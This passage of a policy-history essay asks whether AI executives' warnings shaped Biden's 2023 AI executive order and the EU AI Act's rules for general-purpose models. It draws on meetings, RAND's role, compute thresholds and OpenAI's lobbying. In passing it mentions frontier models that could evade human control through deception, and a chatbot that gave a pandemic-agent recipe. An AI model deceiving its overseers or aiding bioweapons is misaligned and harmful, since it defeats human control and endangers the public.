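Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. He gave two interviews for *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile published in November 2023. That spring he had hosted a briefing by Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of social media. They told him that tools such as ChatGPT would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds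 of speech. According to one attendee, Harris said that society had already fought one battle with AI, over social media, and "we lost". Reed said the meeting hardened his belief that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, could shake the foundations of American life.

Reed evidently held that belief before Harris arrived. He had helped set up Harris's organisation in 2018. In 2020 he co-wrote an essay that attacked Silicon Valley's chief executives as irresponsible and proposed replacing the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Tim Wu, who advised Biden on competition, remembered Reed handing him a list of technology problems early in the administration, with AI as the last item. Reed was looking for a chance to regulate technology companies and would probably have listened to anyone who gave him a reason to do it.

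*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the signing, cites Reed as saying that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad computer-written poetry and heard cloned voices, and was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. The film can't have started the work on the order. It opened on 12 July, as Hagy and Jones (2023) note in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, and officials had said in June that executive orders on AI were coming.

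Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, showed him ChatGPT in the Oval Office that spring. Some accounts date the demonstration to March, but *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Diamond's CNN report from June 2023, puts it in early April. An aide asked the chatbot to summarise a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. In *Arati Prabhakar*, a 2024 TIME profile, she recalled that Biden immediately asked how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. The profile suggests that the order might not have happened without her, but Prabhakar has said that the main change was in the president's sense of urgency. That fits Diamond's report that people in the West Wing had known for weeks that AI should be a top priority.

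Diamond's report deserves more weight than the later accounts because he wrote it four months before the signing, when his sources had no finished order to take credit for. They told him interest in ChatGPT had moved AI from the margins of White House business to the centre. A member of the government's National AI Advisory Committee spoke of a "wake-up call". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the White House until the previous summer, said ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear" that specialists already felt. Several people also credited Jeff Zients, who became chief of staff in February 2023 and knew the technology industry well. Diamond presents the industry leaders' talk of extinction as part of the stir that followed ChatGPT's release, which is what one would expect if ChatGPT had prompted both the warnings and the order.

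Biden and Barack Obama discussed AI by phone in June, according to TheBlaze's summary of aides' comments to NBC News. Biden then asked Obama to consult with the White House team, and Obama stayed in touch with Reed, Zients and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, about the order. *Mission Impossible, Biden Deepfakes and Barack Obama Inspired New White House AI* (2023), which also draws on NBC, adds that Obama spoke to the companies about the risks to national security, misinformation and discrimination. Officials were already preparing executive orders in June, so Obama is more likely to have affected the order's contents than the decision to issue one.

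Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, has said more than most about future systems. In March 2025 he told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive only after Biden left office. This is much closer to what Altman and Amodei were saying than to Reed's worries about scammers. Buchanan now does some advising for Anthropic, which might make him kinder to its chief executive. Yet he traces his views to research he read before he entered government in 2021. He also says Sullivan, his superior, listened to a small group of advisers while most of Washington was thinking about Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

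### What the executives told the White House

The executives had the chance to warn the administration. The New Statesman reported that people from OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed its officials on how little the companies understood their own models. By early June, Altman had discussed AI with Harris, cabinet members and at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023).

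Much of what Altman said in these meetings was not an executive warning in the sense used here. He demonstrated ChatGPT over breakfast, previewed GPT-4 and called for regulation. In March he told Representative Ted Lieu that AI might cut the working week from five days to one, a forecast about jobs. He did brief the Senate Intelligence Committee on security risks on the day of his public testimony. But most of the contacts The New York Times describes were with Congress, which did not write the order.

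The meeting of 4 May 2023 is the best-documented contact between the executives and the White House, and most of the warnings there came from the White House. Biden told the four chief executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (Miller, 2023) reported that he had made a similar point a month earlier. By 4 May he had also seen the ChatGPT demonstration, and senior officials had begun meeting two or three times a week about AI. The meeting therefore can't explain why Biden took up the subject.

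The meeting could still have changed Biden's mind about which dangers mattered most. ITPro's *White House targets close relationship with AI CEOs on safety* reports that the discussion ended with the companies committing to responsible development, but almost any conversation could have ended that way. Brad Smith of Microsoft also told The New York Times that his company and OpenAI had coordinated their messages beforehand, so the four chief executives were not giving independent accounts.

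### From the meeting to the voluntary commitments

The White House gave the four companies a month to propose rules for their industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Reed's office then worked with them to draft commitments they might accept, and seven companies agreed to the result in July. Some critics called the commitments toothless. Officials replied that they were what was possible in a month.

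This was bargaining rather than warning, even though the rules were voluntary. The same firms did both within a few weeks, so a list of meetings isn't enough to tell the two apart.

Companies whose leaders had signed the Statement on AI Risk did not promise more than the others. Meta, none of whose leaders signed, made the same commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so did Microsoft and Google, whose chief executives had not signed. This counts against the idea that the warnings made the bargaining easier because a chief executive who had just signed a statement about extinction would be embarrassed to refuse a safety test. All seven companies faced a White House that wanted an announcement and could threaten them with something worse.

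The order built on the companies' commitments, as Boak and O'Brien reported. In October Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their tests. The companies had already accepted the principle in July, which must have made it easier to make mandatory. They also helped describe what good testing meant. In both ways, they influenced the order's content through negotiation.

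### Civil rights and workers

The order's sections on civil rights grew out of work that began before ChatGPT was released. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office in 2022, spent months that year on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under Reed's guidance. The 73-page blueprint covers harms such as algorithms that unfairly decide who can get credit. Nelson told Politico Magazine that Reed cared particularly about stopping algorithms from worsening discrimination. In early 2023 Biden signed a separate order directing agencies to root out bias in the AI they used.

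Outside groups then worked to keep this agenda from losing attention to newer worries. Boak and O'Brien describe significant pressure from labour and civil rights organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Washington non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, said late that summer that she and her allies were trying to keep the White House focused on algorithmic bias as generative AI changed the conversation. She was "thrilled" after the signing, and one of the provisions she liked directed the housing department to look into AI screening that might break housing law.

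The executives' warnings can't have produced these sections' main ideas, which were in print before the warnings began. They may have affected the sections indirectly, by alarming people like Givens into lobbying harder. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's reporters, who wrote that the order's vast scale suggested an effort "to paper over the growing tension" between rival factions on AI. If they were right, the order was so long partly because Biden wanted to satisfy both people who feared extinction and people who feared discrimination by landlords. But many of those who feared extinction were academics and campaigners rather than executives, and Prabhakar has said that the White House deliberately covered a broad set of risks because they would affect different people at different times.

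The opening of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fits the older agenda better than the executives'. Its sentence on the dangers of irresponsible use lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction.

### Watermarks and cloned voices

Officials link the watermarking provisions to things Biden saw and heard. The order told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, so people could tell real messages from fake ones. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden made labelling a priority because of false images, and that he also worried about older Americans getting calls from scammers who sounded like their relatives. At the signing, he joked about watching a fake video of himself and wondering "when the hell did I say that?"

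Reed had the same fear. He told Politico Magazine that voice cloning kept him up at night, and that soon nobody would answer the phone if they couldn't tell whether the caller was real. Harris's group had told him that three seconds of speech was enough to clone a voice, and he repeated the figure to the Associated Press in October. A detail from a private briefing can rarely be traced to an official's public explanation of a policy like this. Other people used the same figure that year, so Reed could have heard it elsewhere, but his use of it is still better evidence of influence than anything comparable for Altman or Amodei.

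The companies contributed here too, since in July they had promised, again as part of the bargain, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Voice-cloning fraud is serious for its victims, but it isn't the catastrophe the executives had warned about.

### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

The reporting duty for very large models is the part of the order closest to the executives' warnings. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is a total amount of arithmetic and not a speed, although KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, gives it as operations per second. Engineers often estimate the total with a simple rule:

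training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. By this rule, training a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If 10,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations per second, this would take about 290 days.

The threshold was high for its time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as a way to capture future models and notes that, as of early 2024, no publicly known general-purpose model had reached it. That fits the executives' message that the greatest dangers lay in future models. It also fits a less flattering explanation, since a company negotiating over a threshold would prefer one that exempts everything it already sells. A threshold this high is about equally likely under both explanations,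 so it is hardly evidence for either.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the order required developers to report their tests but not to run any, though the reporting requirement put strong pressure on them to do so. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to replace the provisional compute threshold with a fuller definition.

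Officials had practical reasons to choose computing power as the measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several: developers can estimate it before training starts, regulators can check it afterwards, and it costs so much that small firms and universities will stay below the threshold. Critics thought computing power was a poor guide to danger. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research non-profit, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for the measure. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face believed people had proposed it in good faith, but that it was already going out of date because developers were getting more from smaller models.

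Some people in the White House already considered computing power important before ChatGPT. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says he became convinced of its importance between 2018 and 2020. He calls a 2020 paper by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic probably the strongest technical signal. The paper set out scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall predictably as developers train it with more computing power. Buchanan and a few colleagues applied the idea in 2021 and 2022, when they worked on limits on advanced chip exports to China.

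Amodei therefore influenced American AI policy before he became famous for warning about AI, through a finding he published while he worked at OpenAI. Officials could have drawn the same lesson from the paper if he had never warned of catastrophe. Buchanan's account explains why the White House would measure models by computing power, but not why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations rather than 10^25, which the EU later chose.

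That number, 10^26 operations, was in print by July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than 20 others, including academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave it as part of an example of a simple definition of frontier models, which would cover any foundation model trained with more operations than that. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models and a duty to register with regulators and report to them, and it discussed licensing as a way to enforce the standards.

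The order also describes the danger much as the paper does. Anderljung and his co-authors worried about models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gives the same three examples, and its wording of the third is especially close. It leaves out the paper's fourth example, highly persuasive disinformation. Two groups might independently settle on biology and hacking, but they would be less likely to share a round number, a phrase about deception and a reporting duty as well, so either the drafters knew the paper or both groups drew on the same circle of specialists.

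Still, the paper was not an executive warning, because its company authors ranked below the top executives and were proposing rules. Their employers had an interest in the outcome, which puts the paper somewhere between expert advice and lobbying. The heads of the companies mattered indirectly, by employing people to think about catastrophic risk and letting them publish, but this differs from alarming the president with warnings of their own.

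### Biological weapons

The order's provisions on biology went beyond the lower threshold for models trained on biological data. According to AlterNet, Buchanan has since cited the order's "long section on bio" as a sign of how alert the administration was to biological risk. On this subject, the order matches an executive's warning well. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI might within a few years help many more people carry out a biological attack.

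Officials heard this from others too. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, went to a White House briefing with a box of test tubes holding the ingredients for a possible pandemic. A chatbot had given him the recipe. His demonstration could have shaped the order only if it came before drafting ended in October 2023. Cabinet members also tried ChatGPT at a meeting in the summer of 2023, where one of them asked it to make a bioweapon and it failed.

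Reed told Politico Magazine that the White House worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". He would probably not have ranked the two equally if the executives had won him over, so his comment is a reason for caution about how much they influenced him.

### RAND and the funded fellows

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the American government, had helped to draft the order. *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Best of AI's summary of the report, says the evidence came from an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. It also says the provisions RAND promoted included the reporting requirements for powerful models. The report interested critics because RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed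 mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who opposed the order, wrote in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that Matheny had admitted RAND's role days before the signing (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains the reporting duty. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday says that RAND exists to carry out research and share its expertise with policymakers. The researcher who spoke to Politico objected that RAND had gone beyond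 technical assistance and become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions, according to a passage quoted by Liberty Nation.

The two sides disagree about whether RAND behaved properly, but they agree that it recommended provisions that ended up in the order, which is what matters for the causal question. Hiday's account gives a fairly safe minimum for RAND's influence, because a spokesperson answering hostile reporters has a reason to play it down. The chief executive was talking to his own staff and had a reason to exaggerate it.

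Cruz's other piece of evidence is weaker. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had made to a Senate panel on 19 September 2023. Biden signed the order only six weeks later, so Alstott may have been repeating to the panel what he and his colleagues had already suggested privately to the White House.

RAND's specialists were working on proposals before the most famous warnings. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, describes an email that Alstott sent on 19 April. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. This was two weeks before the White House meeting and nearly four weeks before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream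 already contained a solution while the executives were still describing the problem.

The same article is mainly about fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create. Horizon paid the salaries of AI specialists in Senate offices and at the departments of defence, homeland security and state. Critics feared that the fellows would turn attention from present harms to distant ones and favour companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term risk. According to a 2022 document that Politico found, the programme welcomed candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also valued ideological diversity.

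Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that the foundation had no active part in choosing the fellows and denied that money motivated it. He argued that rules for frontier models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Hiday said that strict guidelines kept RAND's funders from influencing its findings, and called Matheny, who had joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic, a "financially disinterested trustee". Whatever the motives, the fellowships are weak evidence of influence on the order. Politico's main examples of the fellows' work come from Congress, and a fellow's presence in a department does not show that the fellow drafted anything for the White House.

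The timing of RAND's funding also matters. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, early enough to pay for research that fed into the order. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a further gift of $10.5 million in October, when the drafting was nearly over.

Some of the people involved had also entered government long before. Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny brought in Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy largely funded. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

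This makes it harder to credit the executives with the reporting duty. Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the Statement on AI Risk, so the same foundation supported both the year's best-known warning and the organisation that recommended the rule. People who shared a concern and a source of money were working on both, so the fact that the statement came out in May and the rule in October does not show that one led to the other. The executives were also only partly aligned with this network. Altman agreed with Alstott about licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June because it looked "like picking winners".

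### How strong the case for the executives is

The claim that executives' warnings helped to cause the order narrowly passes its hoop test. Altman was talking to politicians in Washington from January 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the White House, and nobody has produced a document showing a firm decision to issue a broad order before those contacts. The claim fails outright for the order's civil rights sections. The narrower claim that the 4 May meeting put AI on Biden's agenda also fails, because AI was already on it by early April.

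Biden spoke of "enormous danger" to the executives who had been describing it, and the order's definition of a risky model includes one that escapes human control. These facts are only slight evidence that the executives' warnings influenced the order, because academics and policy researchers had described the same dangers.

The clearest evidence that the warnings mattered would be an official saying that a chief executive had changed the president's mind, as Sunak said of himself. Reed, Prabhakar and Zients talked at length to reporters about what had moved Biden. They mentioned his dog, a film and a song about a river dispute, but did not credit Altman or Amodei. Their silence makes it less likely that the warnings were a main cause of the order, but doesn't rule it out. Reed had a reason to leave the executives out, because he wanted the administration to look tough on technology companies.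 Suppose there was a 50% chance of this silence if the warnings were a main cause and a 90% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.56, which lowers a 50% prior to 36%. Someone who thinks Reed would almost never have credited the industry might raise the first figure to 80%, which would lower the prior only to 47%.

The RAND reporting comes closer to a smoking gun for a different explanation of the reporting duty. Nothing public is doubly decisive.

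There is only weak evidence that Biden issued the order because of the warnings. By the spring of 2023 the White House had already published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Biden had just seen ChatGPT write a song. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, regretted what Washington had allowed social media to do. Reed had also watched a privacy bill fail in Congress the year before, which made action by the president alone more attractive. The warnings may have added to the pressure, but every official's account of the order would still make sense without them.

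Officials credit the order's timing mostly to ChatGPT and partly to Zients. The executives' warnings to Sunak at Downing Street may also have hurried the order, if the White House wanted something to show at his Bletchley summit. Biden signed it two days before the summit opened, with Harris about to attend, and he had told his cabinet that month that the rest of the world was looking to America to lead. So far, the closeness of the two dates is the only evidence that the summit affected the timing.

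The case that executives' warnings shaped the order is strongest for its content, and there only for the reporting requirement and the biological provisions. Even for these, the contributions that can be traced came from policy researchers, company staff, RAND and the negotiations of summer 2023. The warnings at most made officials readier to accept the proposals. Altman and Alstott had both wanted licensing, but the order did not include it. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information from companies, whereas a general licensing system would probably have needed an act of Congress.

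## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

Sunak could decide to hold a summit and Biden could decide to issue an executive order, but no one in Brussels could make a law alone. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, amend it separately. Negotiators from all three institutions then agree a common text in meetings known as trilogues. This takes years and produces dated drafts, many of them now public. A researcher can therefore see when a rule for general-purpose AI first appeared, and which warnings came too late to have caused it.

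The presidency of the Council passes to a different government every six months, and that government writes the Council's drafts.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Expressly free of duties |
| 13 May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Many of the duties for high-risk systems |
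| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk duties, with the details left for later |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for foundation models |
| 28 November 2023 | Spanish presidency's draft | Duties for all models, and more above 10^26 operations |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all models, and more above 10^25 operations |

### Rules written before ChatGPT

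The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 (EU Monitor, *COM(2021)206*, 2021) sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A system for choosing between job applicants, for example, would count as "high risk", and its maker would have to meet strict requirements. Most other systems would face few duties or none. A model that could screen applicants, write poems and translate contracts had no obvious place in this scheme.

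The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, lists a position paper on the Act from August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT was released.

Slovenia's draft that November went against the campaigners. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added an article under which a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Whoever put the system to a high-risk use would bear the legal burden. Microsoft and Google argued for much the same division of responsibility.

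France reversed this in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) deleted the Slovenian article and set out the first duties for general-purpose systems. If customers might use a system for something high-risk, its provider would have to manage the risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation for ten years and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties would also apply to open-source systems. A provider could avoid them by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, in good faith, and the draft exempted small and medium-sized firms.

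The French drafters gave their reason in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that comes before a law's articles. They wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", so that a large developer couldn't leave all the legal work to the smaller firm that built a product on its model. Their examples of general-purpose functions included speech recognition and translation, and they didn't mention catastrophe.

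Campaigners were making a similar case that month. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) summarises the argument that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default, and that their creators should share responsibility with European firms, because such software can spread to new uses much faster than the EU can pass new laws. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) also cites a warning from ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, that leaving such systems out could stifle innovation. Open Future dates the institute's paper to 1 May, twelve days before the French draft, so the drafters had probably started work before they could have read it, though they may well have heard the argument earlier. The paper's references include OpenAI's page on applications of GPT-3 and DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, so the companies'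 products had drawn attention to the gap in the law before their chief executives became famous for warnings.

The Czech presidency then softened the French text. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would still apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would first have to consult, study the likely effects and specify in a later act how they should apply. The member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed this version on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers formally adopted it on 6 December (Council of the EU press release, 2022).

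Neither the warnings of 2023 nor ChatGPT can explain why the EU set out to regulate general-purpose AI, because all 27 governments had accepted the principle before the public saw the chatbot. Earlier executive warnings, such as the fears Altman published in 2015, probably didn't prompt the rules either, since the drafters justified them by fairness between suppliers and customers. The Council's position wasn't yet law, and Parliament could have rejected it, but Parliament asked for more regulation instead.

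### The parliamentarians' letter

In November 2022 Parliament's lead committees expected to vote on the Act in the first quarter of 2023. They still hadn't voted when twelve members working on the law published an open letter on 17 April (Agence Europe, *European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*). Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, who were jointly steering the Act through Parliament, led the signatories. The others came from five political groups, including conservatives and Greens.

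In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), the members wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, "widespread public access" to it and the past year's rapid improvements had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They now thought that a law about particular high-risk uses also needed rules for powerful general-purpose systems. They discussed the pause letter only after this, sharing some of its concerns, rejecting its "more alarmist statements" and agreeing that AI needed "significant political attention". They then promised to add "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" to the Act.

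Lawmakers kept the promise that same month by adding rules for the companies building foundation models (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The lead committees approved the rules on 11 May, and the full Parliament did so on 14 June. Developers would have to, among other things, assess risks, prevent their models from generating illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material, according to the TIME investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

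This public letter is the best testimony from the EU's negotiators about why they acted, because they gave their reasons just before writing the rules, without knowing how the negotiations would end. Some caution is needed because politicians like to seem responsive to the news. But members who only wanted to benefit from the pause letter's publicity had no need to call parts of it alarmist. Tudorache repeated the criticism in a comment that Fox News quoted, calling the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist".

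The members credited ChatGPT first, without naming it, and a campaign group second. They addressed AI companies only to ask them to be more responsible, to be more open with regulators and to give assurance that they would "maintain control" over what they were building. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei hadn't signed the pause letter. Altman's Senate testimony, the Downing Street meeting and the Statement on AI Risk all came after the committee vote of 11 May, so they can't have led to the foundation-model duties in Parliament's text.

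The pause letter quoted OpenAI's remark about independent review to support a moratorium that OpenAI hadn't asked for. If this counts as influence, it was slight and came mostly from the campaigners who used the quotation.

Five weeks before Sunak met the executives at Downing Street, the twelve members also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene a global summit on AI. The proposal was therefore already public in Europe when, by his account, Sunak thought overnight of holding a summit.

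### What OpenAI asked for

While Altman was calling for regulation in public, OpenAI's staff were asking European officials for lighter duties. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, a month after the French draft. According to Commission records that Perrigo obtained under freedom of information law, they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", as other big technology companies did, and that the employees hadn't described what good regulation would look like.

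OpenAI gave a fuller answer in September 2022, in a seven-page paper that it says policymakers had requested. It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although customers could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. It called its own safety measures "industry-leading" and suggested that they should be enough to keep its products out of the strictest category. It also made several specific requests:

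- Officials should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work.
- Providers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.
- Drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to check, should not count as high-risk.

The version Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment about text that seems human-written. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights organisation, said an exemption for systems that only help people make decisions was very much what OpenAI wanted. The Council's November 2022 position contains such a provision, for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision.

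Chander compared what a company wanted with what it got, which tends to overestimate influence. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied against heavy duties on general-purpose AI, and many employers and schools might have wanted the exemption for minor uses. OpenAI's paper is still much better evidence of an effect on the rules' content than any of the executives' warnings, because it contains specific requests that readers can check against later drafts.

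OpenAI's staff met Commission officials again on 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter reached the news, and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. According to the Commission's record, they explained that the company could instruct the model to refuse to share information such as how to make dangerous substances. An official who relied only on this meeting would have learned that the danger was real but the company could manage it, which is closer to reassurance than to a warning about catastrophe.

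### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

In London that May, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act, "but if we can't comply we will cease operating". He thought the current draft "would be overregulating" and had heard that the EU was going to pull it back. The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) reports that one change he wanted was a different definition of a general-purpose AI system. DW (2023) reported that he spoke on a Wednesday, which would be 24 May, the day he, Hassabis and Amodei discussed "existential threats" with Sunak. SiliconANGLE dates the remark a day later.

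European politicians reacted angrily. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, wrote that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", as Malay Mail (2023) reported. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said Parliament wouldn't let American companies blackmail it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said individual changes were possible but the general direction would stay the same. Both Greens had signed the April letter. Altman then said OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave.

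The Decoder also passed on a report that Altman had cancelled a planned trip to Brussels, but he met von der Leyen there on 1 June, two days after the Statement on AI Risk was published. By then Parliament's committees had approved the foundation-model duties, so the meeting could have affected only later stages of the legislation.

Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky had committed themselves to rules for foundation models five weeks before Altman spoke. Their defiance shows that his threat didn't soften their position, but not that he hardened it. Any effect he may have had on them that week came from his opposition to the rules.

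### How a company can warn and resist

Leufer thought OpenAI was telling politicians "please regulate us" and then refusing whenever someone offered to turn its own safety practices into law. He summed up OpenAI's paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI's requests may have been partly consistent with Altman's warnings. His warnings and licensing proposal concerned powerful future systems, while much of the EU's draft concerned present uses, such as hiring and schooling. A person can sincerely believe that AI might end in disaster and also that software for drafting exam questions doesn't need strict supervision. This explains OpenAI's requests about exams and job descriptions well enough. It is a weaker explanation for why the company wanted GPT-3 and its other general-purpose systems kept out of the high-risk category, because the powerful models Altman feared would be successors of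 GPT-3.

Ordinary incentives explain much of the gap between executives' warnings and their companies' positions on the draft law. A general warning doesn't commit the speaker to anything specific, but under a draft law a company would have to file particular documents, and its lawyers can estimate the cost. The work is also divided within the company, so the chief executive talks about the decades ahead while a separate policy team deals with legislation and has to answer for this year's products.

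Altman's warnings and OpenAI's lobbying probably pushed the strictness of the rules in opposite directions. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that the warnings made the rules 0 to 3 points stricter and the lobbying made them 0 to 2 points looser. The company's net effect could then be anywhere from 2 points looser to 3 points stricter. Evidence that Altman warned and that OpenAI lobbied doesn't narrow this range, because the calculation already assumes both. Only evidence about the size of each effect would, and that evidence is better for the lobbying. Even the direction of each effect is uncertain, since a threat to leave the EU can annoy legislators into being stricter, and a warning that sounds like advertising can make them dismiss the danger.

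Whether the result favored OpenAI also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the late introduction of "foundation models" as a separate category. This category was less demanding for the company than the French draft, which applied many of the high-risk duties, but more demanding than the Commission's proposal, which had no rules for such models. It also gave negotiators a way to regulate a model for what it can do, regardless of how customers use it, which they later needed. By asking for lighter rules, OpenAI may have helped to create the category that lawmakers then divided by computing power.

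### Von der Leyen's speech

On 13 September 2023, in her annual address to the European Parliament, von der Leyen (2023) read out the Statement on AI Risk in full. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and said that AI was moving "faster than even its developers anticipated". Sunak remembers the executives telling him the same thing. Von der Leyen could have heard this claim from Altman in June, from her own advisers or from the newspapers.

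She used the statement mainly to argue for international action. Her clearest new proposal was a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, including scientists and technology companies and modelled on the IPCC, the body that assesses climate science for governments. She traced the AI Act to her earlier promise to bring forward legislation within her first hundred days. She asked Parliament and the governments to adopt it as soon as possible, but didn't ask for stricter rules on the largest models.

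The speech is better evidence that the executives and scientists had reached the Commission's president than that they changed the law, though it suggests how they might have done so. The Commission takes part in trilogues, and *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a later draft, refers in its heading to an earlier "Commission compromise proposal". So officials who worked for von der Leyen were writing the text on general-purpose models a few months after she quoted the statement. But they also worked for her in 2021, when they wrote a proposal without any such rules, and much besides the statement had happened since then.

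Campaigners used the warnings more directly. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) told the negotiators in *FLI Position Paper* that AI pioneers and "contemporary innovators" were increasingly warning about advanced AI, and that this underlined "the need for a strong AI Act". They also argued that Europe's success in AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent rather than on regulation. The Future of Life Institute had wanted to cover general-purpose AI since at least May 2022, so the warnings gave it new support for a position it already held.

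### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

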